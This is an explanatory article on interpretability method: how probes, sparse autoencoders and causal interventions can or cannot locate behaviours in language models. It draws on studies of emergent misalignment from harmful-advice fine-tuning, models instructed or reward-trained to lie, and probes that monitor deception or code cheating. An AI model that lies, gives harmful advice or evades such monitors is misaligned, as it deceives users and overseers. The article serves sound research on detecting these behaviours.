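# Locating where a trained model stores a behaviour: correlated features and causal interventions

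## What it means to say a behaviour is stored somewhere

In research on how neural networks work internally, localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a trained model are responsible for a behaviour. The parts may be layers, single neurons, directions in the space of the network's internal values, or sets of weights. The behaviour may be recalling a fact, making a verb agree with its subject, inventing sources or giving harmful advice. Researchers often find an internal quantity that rises and falls with a behaviour. Whether this shows that the model stores the behaviour in that place depends on what "stores" means, and the word covers at least four different claims.

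In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available language models, which means they trained the finished models a little further on a small, specialised dataset. The data were answers containing subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with 5,400 answers for each field. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on good advice from the same field. All the models then answered eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and another language model graded the answers. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, gave misaligned answers 35% of the time after training on the bad medical advice and 0% after training on the good. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad data to broad bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

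The group also ran both twins on 44 prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour and compared their features, which are directions in the network's internal values that respond to some describable property. Features labelled as relating to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation were more active in the badly trained model than in its twin. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had already found much the same in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice.

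The measurement doesn't settle whether the model stores its bad advice in the jailbreak feature. The feature could be a by-product that no later part of the network uses, or it could carry a signal that an earlier part produces. It could also date from the model's original training, with fine-tuning having changed only how strongly other parts activate it. A rise in the feature is also weak evidence by itself. When Vetter and colleagues sorted the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most, the majority had no visible connection with alignment and tracked things like conversation structure, prompt formatting or particular words.

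### The parts of a transformer

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets and that then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, and they change with every prompt. A rise in a feature is a change in activations, whereas fine-tuning changes only weights. Much of the confusion about storage comes from mixing up the two.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the list at every token position. The running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the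 Neuron Basis*, write it as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ is the output of that layer's attention block and mᵢ the output of its MLP block. The sum starts from r₀, the list of numbers that stands for the token itself.

A feature can change at one layer because of weights that changed in an earlier one. The residual stream after layer 31, where Vetter and colleagues did most of their work on Gemma, is the starting list plus two contributions from each layer up to that point. A feature can increase there because an MLP in layer 5 now adds more along its direction, even if no weight from layer 6 onwards has changed.

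An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value goes into the head's output. This is how heads move information from one position to another. The MLP block works on each position separately. It expands the position's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to the entries, and projects the result back down to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as mainly routing information and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. This description is reasonable only as a first guess about where to look.

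When a model writes an answer token by token, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through these keys and values. The cache gives "where" another possible meaning, because a fine-tuned behaviour could already be present in the cached prompt when the answer begins, or could arise only as the fine-tuned weights produce the answer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) set out to test this distinction.

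The base model is the model before fine-tuning. It has the same architecture as the fine-tuned model, so any difference in their behaviour on the same input must come from the values of their weights. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to each chosen one. They chose all the attention and MLP projections in the network, so the change that makes Gemma give bad advice could still be in any layer, or in all of them.

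### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Inspecting single neurons is often uninformative because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each on (1) or off (0), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, the first feature is on; if h is −1, the second is on; and 0 normally means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel out. If each is on independently in 1% of inputs, that happens in about one input in 10,000. Three features can similarly fit into two dimensions, as arrows 120 degrees apart, provided they rarely occur together. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.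 Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also appear in a network that has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this kind of packing. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, nearly all of whose entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry. In the standard version, training minimises

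‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. The entries of z are the SAE's latents, and they are what the experiments above compared. The SAE for Gemma has about 262,000 of them, with around 50 active at a time; the one for GPT-4o has 2.1 million. A latent gets its name afterwards, when a person or another language model looks at the texts on which it is most active. So a latent called "jailbreak persona" is part of a fitted description of the activations, and nothing in the fitting refers to what the model goes on to do. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, accordingly class SAEs as correlational. To show that a latent matters, someone has to intervene on it.

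### Four claims about storage

*Representational localisation* is the claim that the relevant information is recoverable from a small set of sites. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that receives only the activations at those sites and must predict the property on examples it was not trained on. A good score shows that the information is present at those sites, but other sites may do just as well. The stronger claim that the information is mainly there needs a comparison with the rest of the network or with other sets of the same size. A poor score may mean only that the probe is too simple to recover the information. In the example of two features sharing one number, the best linear readout captures half the variance of each feature however rarely the two occur together, while a readout with one simple nonlinearity is nearly perfect when the features are rare.

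*Causal localisation* is the claim that intervening on a small set of sites changes the behaviour in a specified way, without wrecking the model's output in general. Mueller and colleagues put this in terms of mediators. A mediator is anything on the path between input and output through which the one affects the other. To measure its contribution, the experimenter runs the model on an input x and records some score m, then runs it again on the same input while forcing the mediator z from its natural value z₁ to another value z₂. The difference is the indirect effect:

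IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. That value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value z would have had on a different prompt, and these tests can give different results. It also matters whether the experiment showed that removing the site's contribution stops the behaviour, which means the site is necessary, or that adding the contribution produces the behaviour, which means the site is sufficient. A feature that is more active does not necessarily have more influence. In the four models that Vetter and colleagues studied, the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with how well pushing on the feature produced misaligned answers.

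There are grades within these two claims. For features, Shi and colleagues distinguish six:

- the activations carry some information about the feature;
- a stated kind of decoder recovers its value to a stated accuracy;
- the method has found the feature's actual direction;
- a reconstruction built from the features can replace the original activations without changing what the model does;
- intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway;
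- the whole account predicts the results of interventions that nobody used in building it.

They do not treat the list as a ranking in which each item guarantees the weaker ones. For instance, a feature's value can be recoverable while its direction remains undetermined.

*Editable localisation* is the claim that changing the weights in a restricted region changes the behaviour, including on rephrased prompts, and leaves unrelated behaviour alone. One successful edit shows that changing that region can alter the behaviour. To show that the region is an especially good place to edit, the experimenter has to try the same kind of edit, with the same limit on changes, in other regions. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is evidence for the causal claim but not for this one.

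None of this yet shows which weights training changed to produce the behaviour. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this *source question* in *Weight Patching*. They argue that a module can look decisive in tests on activations because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier modules, even if its own weights do not implement the capability. Suppose fine-tuning changes an MLP in layer 5 but not an attention head in layer 20, which carries the MLP's result towards the answer. A probe finds the signal at the head, blocking the head stops the behaviour, and rewriting the head's weights could stop it too. The head then passes the representational, causal and editable tests even though fine-tuning did not change it.

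Evidence about a source has to involve the difference between the two sets of weights, for example by moving one component's fine-tuned weights into the base model and measuring how its behaviour changes. The answer therefore depends on which two models are compared. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have learned misaligned personas during its original training on large amounts of text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplified them. If so, comparing the base and fine-tuned models would find the change that amplified the personas, but most of the mechanism that produces them would lie in weights that both models share. Which training documents a behaviour came from is a separate question from where it is located in the network.

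### Prompts, units and budgets

Each of these claims depends on details that are easy to leave out, especially the prompts. Gemma's 35% is the rate of misaligned answers to eight questions, where an answer counts as misaligned if the grader scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The shifts in its features are averages over 44 prompts. A different set of prompts could produce a different rate and a different ranking of features.

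The unit of analysis matters at least as much. Mueller and colleagues list the common choices: a whole layer, a block within it, an attention head, a neuron, a group of neurons, or a direction that cuts across neurons. Researchers can easily search neurons one by one, but searching groups is much harder because n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups. To find directions that cut across neurons, they need an extra tool such as a probe or an SAE.

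Whether a behaviour counts as localised can depend on the coordinates used to describe the layer. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons and two features, one feature to each neuron. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both. Someone studying individual neurons would correctly report that each feature is spread over the whole layer. But the layer has lost no information, and the two feature directions are still at right angles. Each feature can also correctly be called localised, because it lies along a single axis in the rotated coordinates.

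Arora and colleagues found something comparable in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. They studied subject–verb agreement, for example whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is", and looked for small sets of units that preserve the model's preference for the right verb when every other unit is set to its average value. The sets had to be about 100 times larger when the units were entries in the outputs of the MLP blocks than when they were neurons inside the blocks, although a single matrix multiplication separates the two. They suspect the reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a significance that individual output entries lack. The count also depended on the search method. With a better method of ranking units by importance, about 200 neurons preserved the preference almost perfectly, roughly as few units as with SAE features.

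The last part of the claim is its budget, the number of units it allows. With a large enough budget, every behaviour has a location, because the whole model produces every behaviour. Budgets in different units can't be converted into one another. One SAE direction in Gemma's residual stream counts as one latent, but it can involve all of the more than 5,000 numbers that make up the stream at each token. Even a count of neurons depends on whether the same neuron at two token positions counts once or twice (Arora and colleagues count it twice). Another group could check the claim that about 200 MLP neurons, counted separately at each position, are enough for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B on four simple sentence types, or compare those neurons with a rival set of 200. It is much harder to know what would count against the claim that the model stores its grammar in the MLPs.

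## Why covariance cannot identify the source of a behaviour

Researchers can specify the prompts, units and budget for a claim about location and still rely on the wrong kind of evidence. The most common evidence is covariance, where an internal quantity is high when the behaviour occurs and low when it doesn't. Covariance can't establish where a behaviour comes from, however strong it is and however many prompts are used, and a network small enough to write on one line shows why.

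### Three networks with the same correlations

Let u be a property of the prompt that is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, for example whether the prompt asks for medical advice. Two units inside the network, s and r, both copy u. The output y is 1 when the model gives bad advice and 0 when it doesn't. Network A outputs y = s, network B outputs y = r, and network C outputs y = max(s, r), which is 1 if either unit is 1.

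Someone who records all four values on every prompt gets only two kinds of row, all ones and all zeros, in equal numbers. The records are the same for all three networks. Every correlation is 1, and any other statistic must also agree across the three, including the accuracy of a classifier that predicts y from s or from r. The networks come apart only when an experimenter overwrites a unit. This is how often each then gives bad advice:

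| Network | Output | No change | s set to 0 | r set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | s | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| B | r | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| C | max(s, r) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In network C, either unit alone is enough to keep the behaviour at its full rate, so an experimenter who disables units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The records can't distinguish the networks because s and r are equal on every prompt. The networks' outputs differ only when one unit is 1 and the other is 0, and an intervention can create that case. It is useful to activate units as well as remove them. On prompts where u is 0, setting s to 1 produces bad advice in A and C, and setting r to 1 produces it in B and C. This reveals both units in C, which single removals miss. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, therefore recommends combining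 the two tests by turning a component off when it is active and on when it is inactive.

Even if s and r have always agreed, it matters which one the output depends on. Someone trying to remove the behaviour from network A would delete r and leave the behaviour unchanged if they picked the wrong unit. The difference also matters when the model is given new prompts or trained further, since either could make the two units disagree for the first time.

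### Common causes, unused copies and redundancy

In network A, r rises with bad advice only because u is a common cause of both. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how this could happen in a language model. If the activations at some layer accurately predict whether the model will refuse a request, an earlier layer may encode a different concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. The layer under study then needn't contribute to the refusal.

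The unit r in network A is also an unused copy. It holds accurate information about u, but no later part of the network uses that information. Such a copy correlates with the behaviour because the two have a common cause, and the correlation can be perfect.

Network C shows redundancy, which philosophers call overdetermination. For example, two stones hit a bottle at once, and either would have broken it. Mueller gives a more realistic example, in which one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both make country names more likely. On a narrow set of prompts, the two neurons could have nearly the same effect.

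Neuroscience has a real example of this. When a mouse prepares a movement, activity in a motor region of both brain hemispheres predicts what it will do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that briefly silenced this region. Activity recovered soon after the silencing ended if only one side had been silenced, but did not recover before the end of the waiting period if both had. This showed that either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Recordings alone would not have shown this, because the two hemispheres were equally predictive.

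Redundancy as complete as in network C may be rare in language models. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large model, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable result. Researchers had, however, already documented backup components that take over when another component is removed.

A feature can also covary with a behaviour because the behaviour causes the feature. If network A had an extra unit t that copied y, t would predict bad advice perfectly, but setting it to 0 would change nothing, because s would already have determined the behaviour. The order of computation rules out some of these cases, since an activation at the last token of the prompt can't be an effect of an answer that doesn't exist yet. But a language model generates each token using the answer so far as input, so a feature's average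 over the answer's tokens may be high because the bad advice is already in the text. Even before the first word of the answer, a feature in a late layer may reflect something that earlier layers have determined and that reaches the output by another route.

More varied prompts can partly solve this problem. If s and r disagree on even a few prompts, the experimenter can see from the records which one the output follows, and so can tell A from B. Real features seldom match as exactly as these two units, so well-chosen prompts can eliminate many false candidates without any intervention. However, they only distinguish between explanations that predict different results on those prompts, and the experimenter has to think of these explanations in advance.

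### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation tells us about another. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) describes each level as needing more detailed information than the one below it.

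An intervention can have the opposite effect to the one an association suggests. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2021) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves the resistant people and kills everyone else. Only resistant people develop high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. Of the people who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% would survive if nobody did. Similarly, a feature in a language model might be most active on prompts the model handles well, yet make the answers worse if someone turned it up on every prompt.

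Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but different results under some interventions. The networks A, B and C are a small deterministic example. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of models with n variables in which the information still missing about interventions grows in proportion to n², even with unlimited observations.

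Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to research on language models, with refusal as their example. If the activations at a layer predict whether a model refuses, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal. A counterfactual claim is about a single run, for instance that a certain change in the activations would have made the model refuse a harmful request it complied with. Extending that claim to other prompts requires further argument.

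Joshi and colleagues also hold that activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, falls short of the counterfactual level because it comes without a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for claims about raw activations. We can't observe how a patient who died would have responded to a different treatment, but we can rerun a network on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one activation changed. Bareinboim and colleagues mention deterministic relationships as an exceptional case in which facts about interventions can determine the counterfactual ones. Requiring a model of what stays fixed makes more sense for claims about concepts, such as "If the model had represented this request as harmful, it would have refused." Changing a vector and rerunning the network tests that claim only if the vector represents harmfulness.

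Joshi and colleagues had language models rate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often wording goes beyond evidence. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than their method allows. The study's codebook assigns "stores", "encodes" and "computes" to the counterfactual level, which is the highest. Thirty-six claims rested on observation alone, and 23 of those used wording from that level. The study measures phrasing and doesn't show that the findings are wrong. The 53.5% figure is also uncertain. It falls to 47% if certain conventional phrases don't count, and the seven language models, which rated the claims separately, agreed only moderately. Still, readers who see "stores" in this literature have reason to check what the researchers did.

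### The objection that the wiring is known

Confounding makes correlation a weak guide to causes in medicine, where nobody can see all the mechanisms in a body. The same problem arises in neural networks, even though anyone who has a network's weights has every mechanism in it.

The objection is partly right. Bareinboim and colleagues agree that once someone has a fully specified causal model, they can work out any causal effect directly or by simulation. But the wiring on its own tells us only which effects are possible. The three networks can share a single wiring diagram if the output is

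y = max(wₛs, wᵣr)

where wₛ and wᵣ are two weights. They are 1 and 0 in network A, 0 and 1 in network B, and both 1 in network C. The diagram shows a line from each unit to the output in all three cases.

In this example, reading two weights is enough to identify the source of the behaviour. In a real network, as Mueller points out, the number of paths between two units grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. If each layer had 1,000 units and each unit fed every unit in the next layer, a billion paths would run between two units four layers apart. How much each path carries also changes with the prompt, because attention heads draw on different tokens and different MLP neurons become active. Identifying the source therefore requires computing what a unit contributes on the prompts of interest. One way is to intervene by changing the unit and rerunning the network. Another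 is to use a gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change and so approximates an intervention. A gradient can miss the same things an intervention can. For example, when s and r are both 1 in network C, lowering s slightly has no effect.

Researchers can record every activation in a network and know the order in which the network computes them, but standard methods of causal discovery still cannot reliably replace interventions. These methods look for variables that become independent once another variable is held constant, and use the pattern to work out which ones are linked. They fail when one variable completely determines another. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X. Once either X or Y is known, the other adds no information about Z. The widely used PC algorithm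 therefore deletes both links to Z, although X affects Z through Y.

The layers of a transformer form this kind of chain, because the residual stream at all token positions after one layer determines the residual stream after the next. The two units in the example have the same problem. Testing whether r matters when s is constant requires prompts on which r varies while s doesn't, and there are none. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) concludes that only data from interventions can identify variables that are fully determined by their causes.

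If the source of a behaviour means the weights that training changed, a feature can predict the behaviour perfectly without being computed by those weights. Suppose the two weights are both 0 in the base model, so it never gives bad advice, and fine-tuning raises wₛ to 1, producing network A. In network A, s and r both predict bad advice perfectly, but they take the same values on every prompt as they did in the base model, and the weights that compute them haven't changed. Fine-tuning has changed only wₛ, which determines how s affects the output. Setting s to 0 would correctly identify s as a mediator, but wouldn't show that fine-tuning changed only its effect on the output.

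### What correlations can establish

Covariance does support a causal conclusion when the experimenter controls one of the two variables. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives rules for brain recordings that also apply to neural networks. If an experimenter assigns stimuli at random and a brain signal varies with them, the signal is an effect of the stimulus. If the signal instead varies with a later response, it may be a cause of that response, but the two could also share a common cause. In the example, prompts that differ only in u show that u affects both s and r, but they do not show whether those units affect the output.

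Correlation is also a quick way to find candidates. Recording activations on a set of prompts gives a score for every SAE latent at once, whereas testing by intervention takes a separate run for each latent on each prompt. But the latents with the highest scores may not be the best candidates. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on activations from GPT-2 small as it completed sentences that required choosing between two names. Some latents responded very strongly to one particular name. When fifteen of these were removed together, the model still ranked the correct name above the other on 98% of prompts. Among these latents, the more selective ones tended to have less causal effect (a correlation of −0.56). This result comes from one small model on one task.

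A feature's weight in a classifier that uses many features at once is also an unreliable guide to whether the feature causes the behaviour. Weichwald and colleagues show that such a classifier may rely on a feature that has no connection with the behaviour, because it helps to cancel noise in another feature. The classifier may also ignore a cause if a later feature already carries the same information. For example, if an early feature in a network affects the behaviour only through later ones, a classifier with access to those later features does not need it.

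A correlate can predict behaviour without causing it. In network A, a monitor that reads r would catch every piece of bad advice, even though r is an unused copy. The monitor would work as long as r matched s. It is reasonable to expect that match on prompts like those already tested, but it is a guess on others.

Finally, correlational evidence can exclude possibilities, but one feature's lack of correlation with a behaviour excludes less than it seems to. Weichwald and colleagues accept that a feature statistically independent of a response can't be its cause, but only on the assumption of faithfulness, meaning that no real link is hidden by coincidence. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists ways in which the assumption fails, including when two paths cancel out and when variables combine by exclusive or. As an example of exclusive or, suppose the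 output is 1 when exactly one of s and an unrelated unit v is 1, and v is 1 for half the prompts whatever s is. Then s has no correlation with the output, yet flipping s flips the output on every prompt.

A stronger kind of exclusion doesn't need the assumption. Take a set of activations that every path from input to output must cross, known as a cut. In a transformer, the residual stream at all token positions after a given layer is one, because later layers receive nothing else. If h stands for all the activations at the cut and c for everything in the prompt apart from u, then

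I(u; y | c) ≤ I(u; h | c)

where I(u; h | c) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that h reveals about u to someone who already knows c. For prompts that come in both versions, with u = 0 and with u = 1, a value of zero means that changing u alone doesn't change the activations at the cut. Later layers then can't depend on u, whatever they compute. The simplest case is a pair of prompts that differ only in u and produce identical activations across the whole cut, since the rest of the network must then treat them identically. Holding the rest of the prompt fixed is essential. Suppose the cut held only a unit that is 1 when exactly one of u and an unrelated property is 1, and that property is on for half the prompts whatever u is. The unit would reveal nothing about u by itself, yet flipping u would flip it every time. The cut has to be complete. The residual stream at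 the last token alone is not enough, because attention heads in later layers can still fetch information from earlier tokens.

The inequality implies that if bad advice depends on u, changing u must change the full residual stream after every layer. Finding information about u at layer 31 is therefore no evidence that the behaviour is located there.

A failed probe doesn't show that the activations at the cut carry no information about u, which is what the inequality requires to exclude anything. It is evidence only against the claim that a stated kind of decoder reaches a stated accuracy, which Shi and colleagues treat separately. Suppose one unit holds an unrelated property k, which is 1 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest, and another unit is 1 when exactly one of k and u is 1. Neither unit correlates with u, and the best least-squares linear readout of the two explains none of u's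 variance. But u is exactly the absolute difference between them, which two MLP neurons can compute. A probe may also fail because it had too few training examples or read the wrong token position. The rest of the network is also a much more powerful decoder than a linear probe. Gemma 3 27B has 31 more layers after layer 31, and any of them might use information the probe couldn't find.

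## What probes and selective neurons show

A successful probe is hard to interpret too. Its score may come from what the probe itself learned in training, and the network may not use the information the probe found. Researchers began developing controls for both problems around 2019. In 2026 several groups applied tougher tests to probes for truth and error, and to a small set of neurons that predict hallucination.

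### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs a model on labelled examples and records an activation vector h for each one. The model's weights stay fixed. The probe has only a matrix A and a vector b, and its output is

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, one for each label. With two labels, the probe amounts to a direction w and a threshold, and an example's score is how far h lies along w. Besides accuracy on new examples, a common measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in the wrong order.

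Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's score could come from memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. ELMo can't contain these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe was hardly any better at parts of speech but far better at memorising, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

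Accounting for selectivity can also change where a property appears to be stored. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would make memorising easier.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need some kind of baseline but objected to the design of these controls. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes the control a poor match for the real task.

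Newer control tasks test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information besides position.

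### Information the model does not need

A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether the model needs it for its task. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy was 81.1% for the same kind of network trained on an equal number of ordinary examples.

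Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were already trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in that kind of network fell from 78.3% to 62.9%. Similarly, a probe on a fine-tuned language model may find a property that the model learned earlier and that fine-tuning didn't change.

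Elazar and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which is to remove the property and measure how the model's behaviour changes. One way to do this is to train a linear probe, take its direction w (scaled to length 1) and subtract it from every activation:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The experimenter then trains another probe on what remains and repeats the process until no linear probe does better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues applied this kind of test to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, and found that a high probe score didn't mean the model used the property to predict words.

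If amnesic probing leaves a nonlinear trace of the property, the model can keep using it, and the test understates the property's importance. The subtraction may also remove other information that lies along the same directions, which makes the test overstate the property's importance. Removing random directions for comparison shows how much damage any subtraction of that size does, but it can't show that the property was the only thing removed.

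### Which parts of a truth probe matter

A probe's direction can affect a model's answers even if the features that dominate the probe do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They told the model to respond deceptively to factual statements with "True" or "False", and recorded its layer 20 activations just before it answered. An existing truth probe separated true from false statements using these activations, with an AUROC of 0.98.

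To split the probe's direction into parts, they used an SAE with 16,384 features and ranked the features twice. The first ranking used |w·dᵢ|, the alignment between the probe's direction w and the direction dᵢ of feature i. The second used the gradient of

M = logit(True) − logit(False)

with respect to each feature's activation, where a logit is the model's raw score for a word. This estimates how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature. The two rankings had little in common. Of the top 100 features in each, 12 appeared in both, although chance would give fewer than one.

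Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. Removing a larger shared set of 54 features changed 27%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the changes did not come from a general breakdown.

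Selection explains some of the gap between the shared and probe-only features, because the shared ones were chosen partly for their influence on the output the experiment measured. But it can't explain all of it, because in repeated runs the 16 features with the largest gradients changed only 5.4% of answers, while 16 shared features changed 12.1%. When the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, with shared features changing 12.2% of answers and probe-only ones changing 8.5%.

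The model does use the direction the probe found, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, and removing just 16 features changed nearly as many (17.6%). The group chose those features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active each feature is as well as its alignment with the probe, and used no gradients from the model's output. Alignment alone was a poor guide to which features mattered.

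The shared features did not control honesty either. Across 800 statements, removing them switched 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model became more inclined to answer "False", whether or not that was correct.

The method also depends on how much of the probe's signal the SAE preserves. When the group tried it on a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, the SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of that signal. Removing SAE features had almost no effect on the probe's predictions from the original activations, and the group drew no causal conclusions from that case.

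### When two labels coincide

Researchers can also misname what a probe detects. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, like the units s and r in the earlier example. A researcher who fits a "truth probe" on those trials would get exactly the same probe by fitting an "answer probe". On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for this one probe

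AUROC(answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. A truth probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled lies, which may not be available for a model that has never been caught lying.

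The prompt also states the bit, so a probe with a perfect score here may only be recovering a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, so in that case it was not just recovering a token copied from the prompt.

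If a researcher fits separate probes to a base model and its fine-tuned version, a difference in their scores may come from the probes rather than the models. Jayabahu kept Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed, varied the system prompt in 14 ways, and fitted a new truth probe on the ally trials for each prompt. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while those of a single probe applied to all 14 prompts ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On one prompt, the new probe and the single probe were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986.

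The less accurate probe was better for changing behaviour. Jayabahu added each probe's direction at layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, at various strengths, and measured the share of truthful answers in rival trials where the true bit was 1. That share ranged only from 37% to 52% with the mixed probe's direction, but from 16% to 93% with the ally probe's.

### Errors that a probe detects but steering does not fix

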